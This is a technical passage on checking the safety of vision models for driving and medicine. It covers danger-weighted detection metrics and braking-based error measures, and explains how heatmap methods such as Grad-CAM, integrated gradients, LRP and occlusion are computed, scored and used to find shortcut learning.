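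Even when Patel and Jung chose and used cut-offs in the same condition, the cut-offs kept a median of no more than 33% of correct detections, so the change of condition was not the main cause of this loss. The 1% limit was too strict for this detector and could be met only by discarding most of its detections. Patel and Jung therefore call for a further limit on missed objects, which the team must test in the same conditions.

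### Weighting errors by danger

Recall for a single condition still counts every miss equally. Some researchers therefore weight each object by how dangerous it would be to miss.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use three quantities: the object's present distance, the closest it will come to the car, and the time until it does. They assume that both the object and the car keep their present speed and direction. Each quantity gets a score that is 1 at zero and falls to 0 at a limit the engineer chooses. For an object at distance d and a limit of D, the formula is:

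distance score = 1 − (d / D)², or 0 if d is greater than D

The other two scores work in the same way, but both are 0 if the object and the car are moving apart. The weight combines all three:

weight = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closest-approach score) × (1 − time score)

With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, which the paper uses in one of its examples, the formula gives these weights for three invented pedestrians around a car travelling at about 36 km/h:

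| Pedestrian | Distance | Closest approach | Time until then | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, almost in the car's path | 20 m | 2 m | 2 s | 1.00 |
| Ahead, far to one side | 28 m | 18 m | 2.1 s | 0.95 |
| Behind, as the car drives away | 25 m | Moving apart | Moving apart | 0.31 |

Weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all objects. A detector that misses one of these three people has an ordinary recall of 67%, whichever one it misses. Its weighted recall is 86% if it misses the person behind the car and 56% if it misses the person almost in the car's path. (This assumes that the detector estimates positions and speeds correctly. The paper uses the estimated weight for detected objects, so a detector that makes them look more dangerous than they are can raise its own score.)

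The middle row shows a weakness in the formula. A pedestrian who will never come closer than 18 metres gets almost the same weight as one in the car's path, because a high score on any one of the three quantities produces a high weight. For the same reason, cars parked along the road get weights close to 1 as the test car drives past.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors by how well they found cars in nuScenes, first using ordinary average precision and then a weighted version with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the real car to count, the ranking changed in 567 combinations. When it could be up to 4 metres away, the ranking changed in 1,425.

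A detector called REG1.6 had the highest ordinary score at every matching distance. In one example with a 2-metre matching distance, it fell to fourth place, and SSNREG, which had been second, took the lead:

| Detector | Average precision | Weighted average precision |
|---|---|---|
| REG1.6 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| SSNREG | 0.872 | 0.891 |

The differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The example also comes from the combinations of limits that changed the ranking most. The results show that ordinary average precision is a poor way to choose between two detectors with nearly equal scores, but not that it would lead a company to pick a much more dangerous one.

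*Do such scores predict crashes?*

A new ranking is useful only if it reflects the risk of a crash better than the old one. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation results for a different safety score. This score is higher when the predicted boxes fully cover the object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object. A box placed too far away is dangerous because the car may brake too late. The score had a correlation of 0.93 with the simulated collision rate, compared with 0.70 for mean average precision. This supports weighting errors by danger, but it does not validate the formula that Ceccarelli and Montecchi use.

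Liao and colleagues also trained a driving model to pay more attention to the near side of each object. On nuScenes, the collision rate of the model's planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, but its general detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A team that looked only at the general score would have rejected the model with fewer collisions.

*Measuring danger in physical units*

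Weights between 0 and 1 are hard to interpret because they depend on limits that somebody has to choose. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid an object it had missed. If the object moves at a constant speed or stands still, the formula is:

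braking needed = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which the paper sets at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, a stopped car 50 metres ahead requires braking of 1.1 m/s². If the car is only 10 metres ahead, the required braking is 7.1 m/s², slightly more than the limit on automatic braking in Uber's test vehicle in Tempe. An engineer can compare these figures directly with what the brakes can do.

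Kaul and colleagues measure false alarms by adding up the speed the car would lose by braking. In one recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds. The braking needed never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the total loss was 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the levels the researchers treat as critical. They recommend these measures for finding the errors that deserve attention, but warn that the measures do not replace tests in which the car reacts to what it detects.

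The braking figure does not include how badly a collision would injure someone. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) multiply the urgency of each missed object by the likely severity of the injury. In the accident model they use, a pedestrian hit at 60 km/h has about a 16% chance of dying at age 40 and about a 54% chance at age 75. At 30 km/h, the 40-year-old's chance of dying is below 1%.

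*Why a weighted average still needs a separate limit*

A weighted average can hide a dangerous miss just as an ordinary one can. If a test contains 1,000 objects with an average weight of 0.5, missing one pedestrian directly in front of the car lowers the weighted recall by only 0.2 percentage points. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead uses a score that a single dangerous miss can reduce to zero. In its example of a street scene, a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 100% and its recall 56%, but its safety score is zero because it missed a cyclist with whom a collision would probably be fatal. A score like this reveals the miss, but it would be zero whether the detector missed one such cyclist or five.

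A simpler solution is to divide the test cases by danger as well. The safety engineer can define a condition such as "people in the car's path whom it can only avoid by braking harder than 3 m/s²" and give it its own limit on misses. The team then needs enough independent cases that meet this condition, and good results for pedestrians on the far pavement cannot make up for exceeding that limit.

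## How heatmap checks are made and scored

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass its test in every condition if the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images. A heatmap check tests whether the model used the relevant part of the image to reach the correct output.

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, uses two small networks that tell cats from cars to demonstrate the problem. He trained one on ordinary photographs and the other on the same photographs with a 5-by-5-pixel white marker in the corner of every car picture.

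| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on test images marked in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Marker on every car | 63.0% | 98.0% |

A team whose test images all contained the marker would choose the network that relies on it, and that network's accuracy would fall to 63% in use.

### Four ways to compute a heatmap

Every heatmap method starts from one number in the model's output and gives each pixel or region a value, called its attribution, for its influence on that number. The number is usually the score for one class before the model converts it into a probability, because probabilities hardly change when they are close to 100%. In a yes/no model, a fall in the score from 10 to 6 lowers the probability only from 99.995% to 99.75%, so covering an important part of the image can seem to make no difference. A detector gives scores for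 many boxes, so the engineer also has to choose a box.

*Grad-CAM*

Many image networks contain convolutional layers, which produce feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a wheel, appears at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps of one late layer into a heatmap:

weight of map k = average over all cells of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

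heatmap = sum over k of (weight of map k × Aₖ), or 0 where the sum is negative

Here y is the class score and Aₖ is feature map k. The gradient ∂y / ∂Aₖ is the rate at which the score changes as the value in a cell of the map changes. Suppose a map that responds to legs has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to lane markings has a weight of −0.2. A cell where the maps have values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which becomes 0 because Grad-CAM shows only evidence in favour of the class.

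Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass, in which the network processes the image, and part of a backward pass, which computes the gradients. But the heatmap is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. Enlarging the heatmap makes it smoother but adds no detail. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall is about three cells high, too few to show whether the model relied on the head or the legs.

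The main setting is the choice of layer. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging the gradients can also produce a heatmap that does not reflect the prediction. They describe a variant, HiResCAM, that leaves out the averaging.

*Integrated gradients*

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the score at each pixel, but this can be zero for a pixel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input. The score rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the score is 1.

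Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and changes it in small steps into the real image. It averages the gradients along the way:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂y / ∂xᵢ on the straight path from b to x

Here x is the image and b is the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, so engineers can use the sum to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of that difference, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass.

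The heatmap has a value for every pixel, but these values depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the image has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0 and gets no attribution, however much the model relies on it. A black baseline is therefore a bad choice for checking whether a detector responds to people in black clothing. Using a blurred copy of the image or random noise as the baseline would avoid the problem but produce a different heatmap.

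A colour image also has three values per pixel, which someone has to combine into one. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) found no consensus on how to do this and tried ten ways.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the output score among the pixels. Their method (LRP) works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron has a share of the score, its relevance, which the method divides among the neurons that feed into it according to how much each contributed. The basic rule is:

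Rⱼ = sum over k of (aⱼ × wⱼₖ / total input to k) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and R is relevance. The total input to k is the sum of a × w over all the neurons that feed into k. If k has a relevance of 8 and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, the total is 4 and the inputs get relevances of 6, 4 and −2.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into 50 and −49. The ε rule moves the total away from zero by a small number, ε. With ε = 0.1, the inputs get less extreme values of 25 and −24.5, but half of the relevance is lost. The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. The αβ rule divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β. *EVO-LRP* (2025) specifies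 that α − β must equal 1, which keeps the total unchanged.

LRP needs only one forward pass and one modified backward pass, and it gives a value for every pixel. Its weakness is that it has many settings to choose. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε rule near the output, the γ rule in the middle and a third rule near the image. The tissue-image study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε rule with ε = 1 for the last layer and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticises the need to adjust these choices to each data set.

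Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can give different heatmaps for two networks whose outputs are identical for every image. If engineers rewrite a network to run faster in a car, they should therefore recompute the heatmaps, even if no output has changed.

*Occlusion*

Occlusion treats the model as a closed box. The engineer covers a patch of the image and measures the change in the score:

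attribution of the patch = score for the full image − score with the patch covered

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across images to find out whether a network recognised the object or only its surroundings. The method needs one forward pass for each position of the square, so moving a 32-pixel square 8 pixels at a time across a 224-by-224 image takes 25 × 25 = 625 passes.

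A smaller square gives finer detail but may leave enough of the object visible to keep the score high. Occlusion can also miss a feature that has a substitute. If the model can recognise a pedestrian from either the head or the legs, covering just one hardly changes the score, so neither appears to matter. The grey square may also affect the score because the training images contained nothing like it.

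| Method | Cost per image | Finest detail | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward pass, part of a backward pass | One cell of the feature map, such as 16 × 16 pixels | Layer |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | One pixel | Baseline, number of steps, way of combining colours |
| LRP | 1 forward pass, 1 modified backward pass | One pixel | Rule for each layer, values of ε, γ, α and β, way of combining colours |
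| Occlusion | 1 forward pass per position, such as 625 | About the size of the patch | Size, colour and spacing of the patches |

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them with every heatmap. A heatmap reported without its settings is therefore not usable evidence in a safety case, because an assessor could not reproduce it.

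### Scoring a heatmap against a marked object

To score a heatmap, the software compares it with an outline of the object, usually one that a person has drawn. There are four common measures:

- The peak test asks whether the strongest point of the heatmap lies inside the object. Over many images, the result is the share of peaks that do. Researchers call this the pointing game.
- The attribution share is the attribution inside the object divided by the attribution in the whole image.
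- Rank accuracy takes as many of the strongest pixels as the object contains and gives the share of them that lie inside it.
- Overlap is the intersection over union of the object and the highlighted area. It needs a cut-off to decide what counts as highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the peak value when they drew boxes from heatmaps.

Arras and colleagues proposed both the attribution share, which they call relevance mass accuracy, and rank accuracy. Evaluators have to remove or convert negative values before scoring, and they should also record how they did this.

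Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the object fills 10% of it and holds 60% of the attribution. An evenly spread heatmap would put only 10% there, so the object has six times its proportional share. The average pixel inside it has 13.5 times as much attribution as the average pixel outside. This sounds reassuring, but the same 60% can describe very different heatmaps:

| Where the attribution lies | Peak inside? | Attribution share | Rank accuracy | Overlap |
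|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% evenly over the object, 40% evenly over the background | Yes | 60% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 60% evenly over the object, 40% on a hospital mark of 200 pixels | No | 60% | 80% | 0.83 |
| 60% on 100 pixels of the object, 40% evenly over the background | Yes | 60% | 10% | 0.10 |

The heatmap with the hospital mark gives the strongest reason to suspect a shortcut, because 40% of the attribution lies on 2% of the image. Its rank accuracy and overlap are high, and only the peak test fails. The last heatmap has the lowest overlap, but the model may simply have recognised a person by the head. Arras and colleagues criticise overlap for favouring heatmaps that cover the whole object. They say their own two measures do not have this limitation, but rank accuracy, one of the two, falls just as far as overlap in this example. It is best to use the peak test and the attribution share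 together, and to look for small regions outside the object that hold much of the attribution.

The size and position of the object also affect the scores. If the object fills 70% of the image, an attribution share of 60% is worse than the 70% an evenly spread heatmap would score. Arras and colleagues point out that always picking the centre of the image scores well on the peak test, because photographers tend to put the subject there. A team should therefore calculate what an even heatmap and a central point would score on the same images, and require the model to do clearly better than both.

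A box around a pedestrian includes background, so attribution on the road between the legs would count as correct. A tight outline can exclude attribution that belongs to the pedestrian, because many methods put the highest values on edges. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, extend their outlines by two pixels for this reason.

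If the team suspects a particular shortcut, it can score the heatmap against that region instead. Birchfield counted how often the heatmap's peak fell inside the corner marker, which covers about 2% of the image. For the network trained with the marker, the peak fell inside it in 100% of marked test images with Grad-CAM and 96% with plain gradients. For the other network, the peak never fell inside the marker with either method.

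A low score does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because surroundings can be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly whose heatmap includes the leaf it is sitting on. A low score may also reflect a fault in the attribution method, which these scores were partly designed to test. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with a plain background so that they could assume a good heatmap would fall on the objects. The same assumption cannot safely be made for road scenes.

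### The check, step by step

The following procedure uses an invented pedestrian detector as its example. It assumes that the team has already divided the operating domain into conditions.

1. *Fix the method, the settings and the pass mark.* The team writes down, for example, that it will use Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer, and that the peak must lie on the pedestrian in at least 90% of correct detections in each condition. It should do this before it computes any heatmaps for the check. Arras and colleagues tried many variants of each method and reported the best, which is reasonable when comparing methods. A developer who did the same would be choosing the most flattering picture of the model. To find a sensible pass mark, the team can train one copy of the model with a planted shortcut, as Birchfield did, and see which scores separate it from a copy without one.

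2. *Sample the outputs.* The sample should include correct outputs, wrong outputs and outputs with very high confidence from every condition. Correct outputs can reveal right answers reached for the wrong reason, and wrong ones can show what misled the model. Confident mistakes matter most, because later software is least likely to question them. For a wrong output, the team should compute one heatmap for the class the model chose and another for the correct class, as Selvaraju and colleagues did. By the zero-failure rule, 29 independent images with no peak outside the pedestrian are enough to support the 90% requirement at 95% confidence.

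3. *Compute and score the heatmaps.* With 15 conditions, three kinds of output and 29 images of each, the team needs at least 1,305 heatmaps. Grad-CAM can produce them with 1,305 forward passes and as many partial backward passes, while occlusion with 625 positions would take over 800,000 forward passes. The report should include heatmaps that failed. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM sometimes produced a completely blank heatmap, and they left those cases out. In a safety check, the team should count them as "no result", because they may be concentrated in one condition.

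4. *Have domain experts view a random sample.* The sample must be random because developers tend to show the clearest pictures. Experts can notice problems that a score misses. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, give the example of a detector that relies on only part of the pedestrian and fails when something hides that part. Its heatmaps could have perfect peak and attribution scores. For medical images, the viewers should be clinicians, who can tell a lesion from a harmless spot. They should write down which parts of the image they would expect to matter before they see the heatmap, since it is easy to find a reason for a bright area afterwards.

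5. *Test each suspicion by changing the image.* Suppose the experts think the detector relies on legs. The team takes 200 pedestrians that the detector finds and covers their legs, and the detector now misses 70 of them. Covering an equal area of the upper body makes it miss only 10. The comparison is necessary because any grey patch may cause some misses. The result supports the suspicion, and the team should go on to test people standing behind parked cars. If covering the legs had caused no more misses than covering the upper body, the heatmaps alone would not justify rejecting the model.

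The assessor should run this check on verification data. Developers can run it on internal test data as often as they like, including to decide which images to collect for retraining.

### From single images to a whole data set

Experts can look at only a limited number of heatmaps. If a shortcut appears in 2% of images, a random sample of 30 will contain no example of it about 55% of the time. Hinns and Martens address this problem with segment attribution tables, which summarise the heatmaps of many images by the names of the things in those images.

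For each image, the method needs a heatmap and a segmentation, which divides the image into named parts such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". It then calculates the average attribution of each part:

average attribution of a segment = total attribution of its pixels / number of its pixels

Each table lists the segments of one image with their averages and ranks. The software combines the tables of all images and groups the results by name rather than position, so a watermark that moves from corner to corner still gets a single row. In the earlier example, the hospital mark would rank first because its average is more than three times that of the object.

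There are two ways to combine the tables, and they can rank segments differently. Relative aggregation averages a segment's score over only the images in which it appears, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the score as zero where the segment is absent. In one of Hinns and Martens's horse and zebra tables, the relative averages are 0.0135 for watermarks and 0.0051 for manes. If every image showed a mane but only one in five had a watermark, the absolute average for watermarks would be 0.0027, below the average for manes. A team looking for rare shortcuts should therefore use relative aggregation and show how many images each row is based on.

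To test the method, Hinns and Martens put watermarks of varying text in random corners of zebra photographs. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, each with a different share of watermarked zebras in its training set, and computed LRP heatmaps for watermarked test images. The watermark clearly influenced the model once at least 15% of the training zebras had one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. Beyond that, the accuracy gap between test images with and without watermarks grew from 3.6% to 50%, which meant that the last network had learned only the watermark.

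The experiment shows that the tables can reveal a shortcut before it has much effect on accuracy, but the conditions were favourable because Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" among the 12 segments they gave the segmentation software. For other classes, they asked a chatbot to suggest segments and then edited the list. If nobody thinks to name a shortcut, it won't have its own row in the table. The software also can't outline a shortcut such as a slight colour cast from one brand of camera, and it can mislabel a segment or fail to find it.

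Averaging can hide an important segment too. Hinns and Martens average the positive and negative values in a segment before they drop the sign, so opposite values cancel. In a retina image that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, attribution was positive at the edges of lesions and negative inside them. A table could rank such a lesion low even though the model relied on it heavily.

For a pedestrian detector, the list of segments might include "head", "torso", "legs", "bicycle", "parked car" and "crossing stripes", with a separate table for each condition. If "crossing stripes" ranked above every part of the person, the team could reasonably suspect that the detector misses people who cross elsewhere. The team could test this by removing the stripes from the images and measuring recall again.

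## What heatmap checks catch and what they miss

The best-known shortcut found with a heatmap is a line of text in photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals from people around it.) One classifier was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on the statistics of small image patches. Both were very accurate on the test images.

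For a picture of a horse, the network's LRP heatmap was strongest on the horse and rider, while the other classifier's was strongest in the lower left corner, where there was a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The test images came from the same collection, so the tag helped the other classifier on those too.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident in the label "horse" but hardly affected the network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The researchers had used the heatmap to find the fault without images from any other source, and the edits confirmed it.

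The network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of other images. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to associate it with aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found this second fault with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, it produced four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures. The tag appeared in two groups because its position depended on the shape of the picture. Hinns and Martens warn that a watermark whose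 position varies between pictures would probably be split among several groups, making it harder to recognise as a single shortcut.

### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

In medicine, external tests have found some of the most important shortcuts. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained models on the first two sources, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external testing. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the model scores an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without it.

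| Training images | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The high score came largely from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ranked images only by hospital scored 0.861.

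The external test revealed the problem, but separate scores for each hospital would also have been a strong warning. The same model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models trained on one source. It did better than either of those models in Indiana, although the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few for a precise comparison. So pooling the data made the internal score misleading but did not clearly make the model worse elsewhere.

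To test their explanation, Zech and colleagues created training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as in the internal test. When it was about ten times as common at one hospital, the model's internal score improved but its Indiana score did not.

Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia model, to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They then made coarse heatmaps of the regions that helped identify the hospital. One influential feature was the laterality label, which marks the left or right side of the body. These heatmaps helped explain how a network could recognise a hospital, but they did not show which marks the pneumonia model used.

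In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021), explanation methods showed that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on features unrelated to the disease, and external tests showed that the models failed at new hospitals. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the study combined explanation methods with generative networks, which produce altered images. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. It suggests that the networks may respond to differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned.

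DeGrave and colleagues warn that an external test is not enough either. Suppose most hospitals use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients. A model that recognises portable X-rays could then score well at a new hospital without using any sign of disease. The external test would not reveal this shortcut because it works on the new images too.

Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness, have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each trained to recognise a single property, such as sharpness. If the sharpness network can separate the COVID-19 images in a data set from the others, sharpness is correlated with the diagnosis and a model could learn it as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but found neither in three collections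 curated by medical professionals. A team can use it to check data before training a model, but it cannot show whether a trained model uses the shortcut.

### Do heatmaps reflect the model?

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so there was no real connection between images and classes for it to learn.

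*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) says in its summary that saliency methods may produce similar maps even after these changes. In the random-weights test, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The failed methods mostly traced edges in the image. A simple edge filter can outline a pedestrian without any classifier, even though the outline looks like a sensible explanation.

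*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) showed that uninformative heatmaps can easily score well on the random-weights test. It also showed that strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain strong after the upper layers are randomised, so even a sound heatmap may change only partly. Teams should avoid a method that clearly fails the test, but passing it does not prove that a heatmap is right.

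In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well seven heatmap methods and a group of radiologists located ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. Outlines drawn by other radiologists were the reference. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists, and the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small or irregularly shaped findings. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, describes similar conclusions from a test of eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs.

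These results are a good reason not to use heatmaps to show a doctor exactly where a disease is. They are weaker evidence about whether the heatmaps show what the model relies on. If a model recognises pneumonia from a hospital label, an accurate heatmap should mark the label and so disagree with the radiologist.

Other tests measure agreement with the model more directly, but they can rank the methods differently. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) started with only the parts of a chest X-ray that a heatmap ranked highest and measured the model's score as it added more of the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random selection, while a variant of integrated gradients scored 0.735. However, Grad-CAM's heatmaps looked more focused, and the study advises caution with this measure. A team that reports a good score should therefore say whether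 the score measures agreement with experts or with the model.

### Planted shortcuts

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features a model uses. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut in the training images, confirming that the model relies on it, and checking whether a tool finds it. Birchfield did this with a white marker. Grad-CAM highlighted the marker, but he already knew to look for it.

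Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They trained models that relied on planted features and tested whether explanations would reveal those features to someone who did not already suspect them. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the planted feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heatmaps also suggested that a model relied on a planted feature when it did not.

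Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the most detailed figures. They built eight data sets of 1,000 images and either planted a shortcut in each or strengthened an existing one. In one set, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the other faces had a faint one. A model trained on these images was 94% accurate on validation images with the same bias. On test images with equal numbers of each combination of expression and watermark, it was 51% accurate, no better than guessing.

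Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to sort the images by the shortcut. The exceptions, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, are the most important images to identify because several correction methods give them extra weight. The counts below are calculated from the group sizes and percentages in the study.

| Task and shortcut | Exceptions | Found | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness, biased in both classes | 20 | 19 | 2 |
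| The same task and shortcut, biased in one class | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Smiling or not; boldness of a watermark, biased in both classes | 20 | 13 | 29 |
| Cancer or healthy tissue; a hospital's colour cast, biased in one class | 10 | 9 | 2 |

For the watermark, SpRAy was wrong about more than two thirds of the images it marked as exceptions. For the tissue samples, it found nearly all the exceptions, which were in the cancer class, but assigned the wrong colour to about a third of the healthy samples. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for the other four data sets. Two of these were for recognising blond hair, where the shortcut was the person's gender, which has no single visual sign.

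These results are close to a best case, since Delzer and Bender knew what the shortcuts were. They tried many settings and drew the boundaries between groups by hand, because automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels. A team that didn't already suspect a particular shortcut would not know which of the many possible groupings to trust.

SpRAy also picked out features that nobody had planted. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture, and it often grouped the blond-hair images by background colour. These could be false alarms or real shortcuts that arose by chance. The black bar, for example, appeared only in healthy samples, so a model could have used it to classify them. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the models relied on these features, which a safety team would have to do before dismissing them.

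Sorting errors can also weaken later attempts to correct the model. One method retrains the model with a penalty for responding to the shortcut. It raised the average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and watermark from 51% to 69% with correct labels, but only to 57% with SpRAy's labels.

Other recent methods still depend on what the team already knows. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) train two networks to compare with the model under test. One predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and the other does the original task but learns from data balanced for that attribute. If the model's heatmaps resemble those of the attribute network in ways that the balanced network doesn't explain, the model may be using the attribute. The method can show where in the image the shortcut appears and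 which images it affects, but the team has to name the attribute first.

Comparing two models can make a heatmap score easier to interpret. Hinns and Martens trained one network to recognise activities from photographs that mostly showed each activity in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and a second network on more varied photographs. For all three activities they examined, the person had more influence on the second network than on the first. But across both networks, the person was the most influential part of the image in only one of the six results. The second network was less biased but still relied heavily on the background.

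A heatmap also cannot highlight something missing from the image. If a network has learned that cars have a white marker, it may call an unmarked car a cat because the marker is absent, and the heatmap has no marker to highlight. Bacha and George instead trace a prediction back to parts of the training images. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heatmaps missed.

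### The right region for the wrong reason

A model can rely on a shortcut that is part of the object itself. Suppose a company tests a pedestrian detector on a private track, where most of the people are staff in reflective vests. The detector has learned to recognise the vests (the figures are invented):

| Pedestrians in the test | Number | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vest | 950 | 931 | 98% |
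| Without a vest | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Together | 1,000 | 951 | 95.1% |

The detector meets a 95% threshold if we ignore sampling error, but its recall would be about 41% on a city street where one pedestrian in 100 wears a vest.

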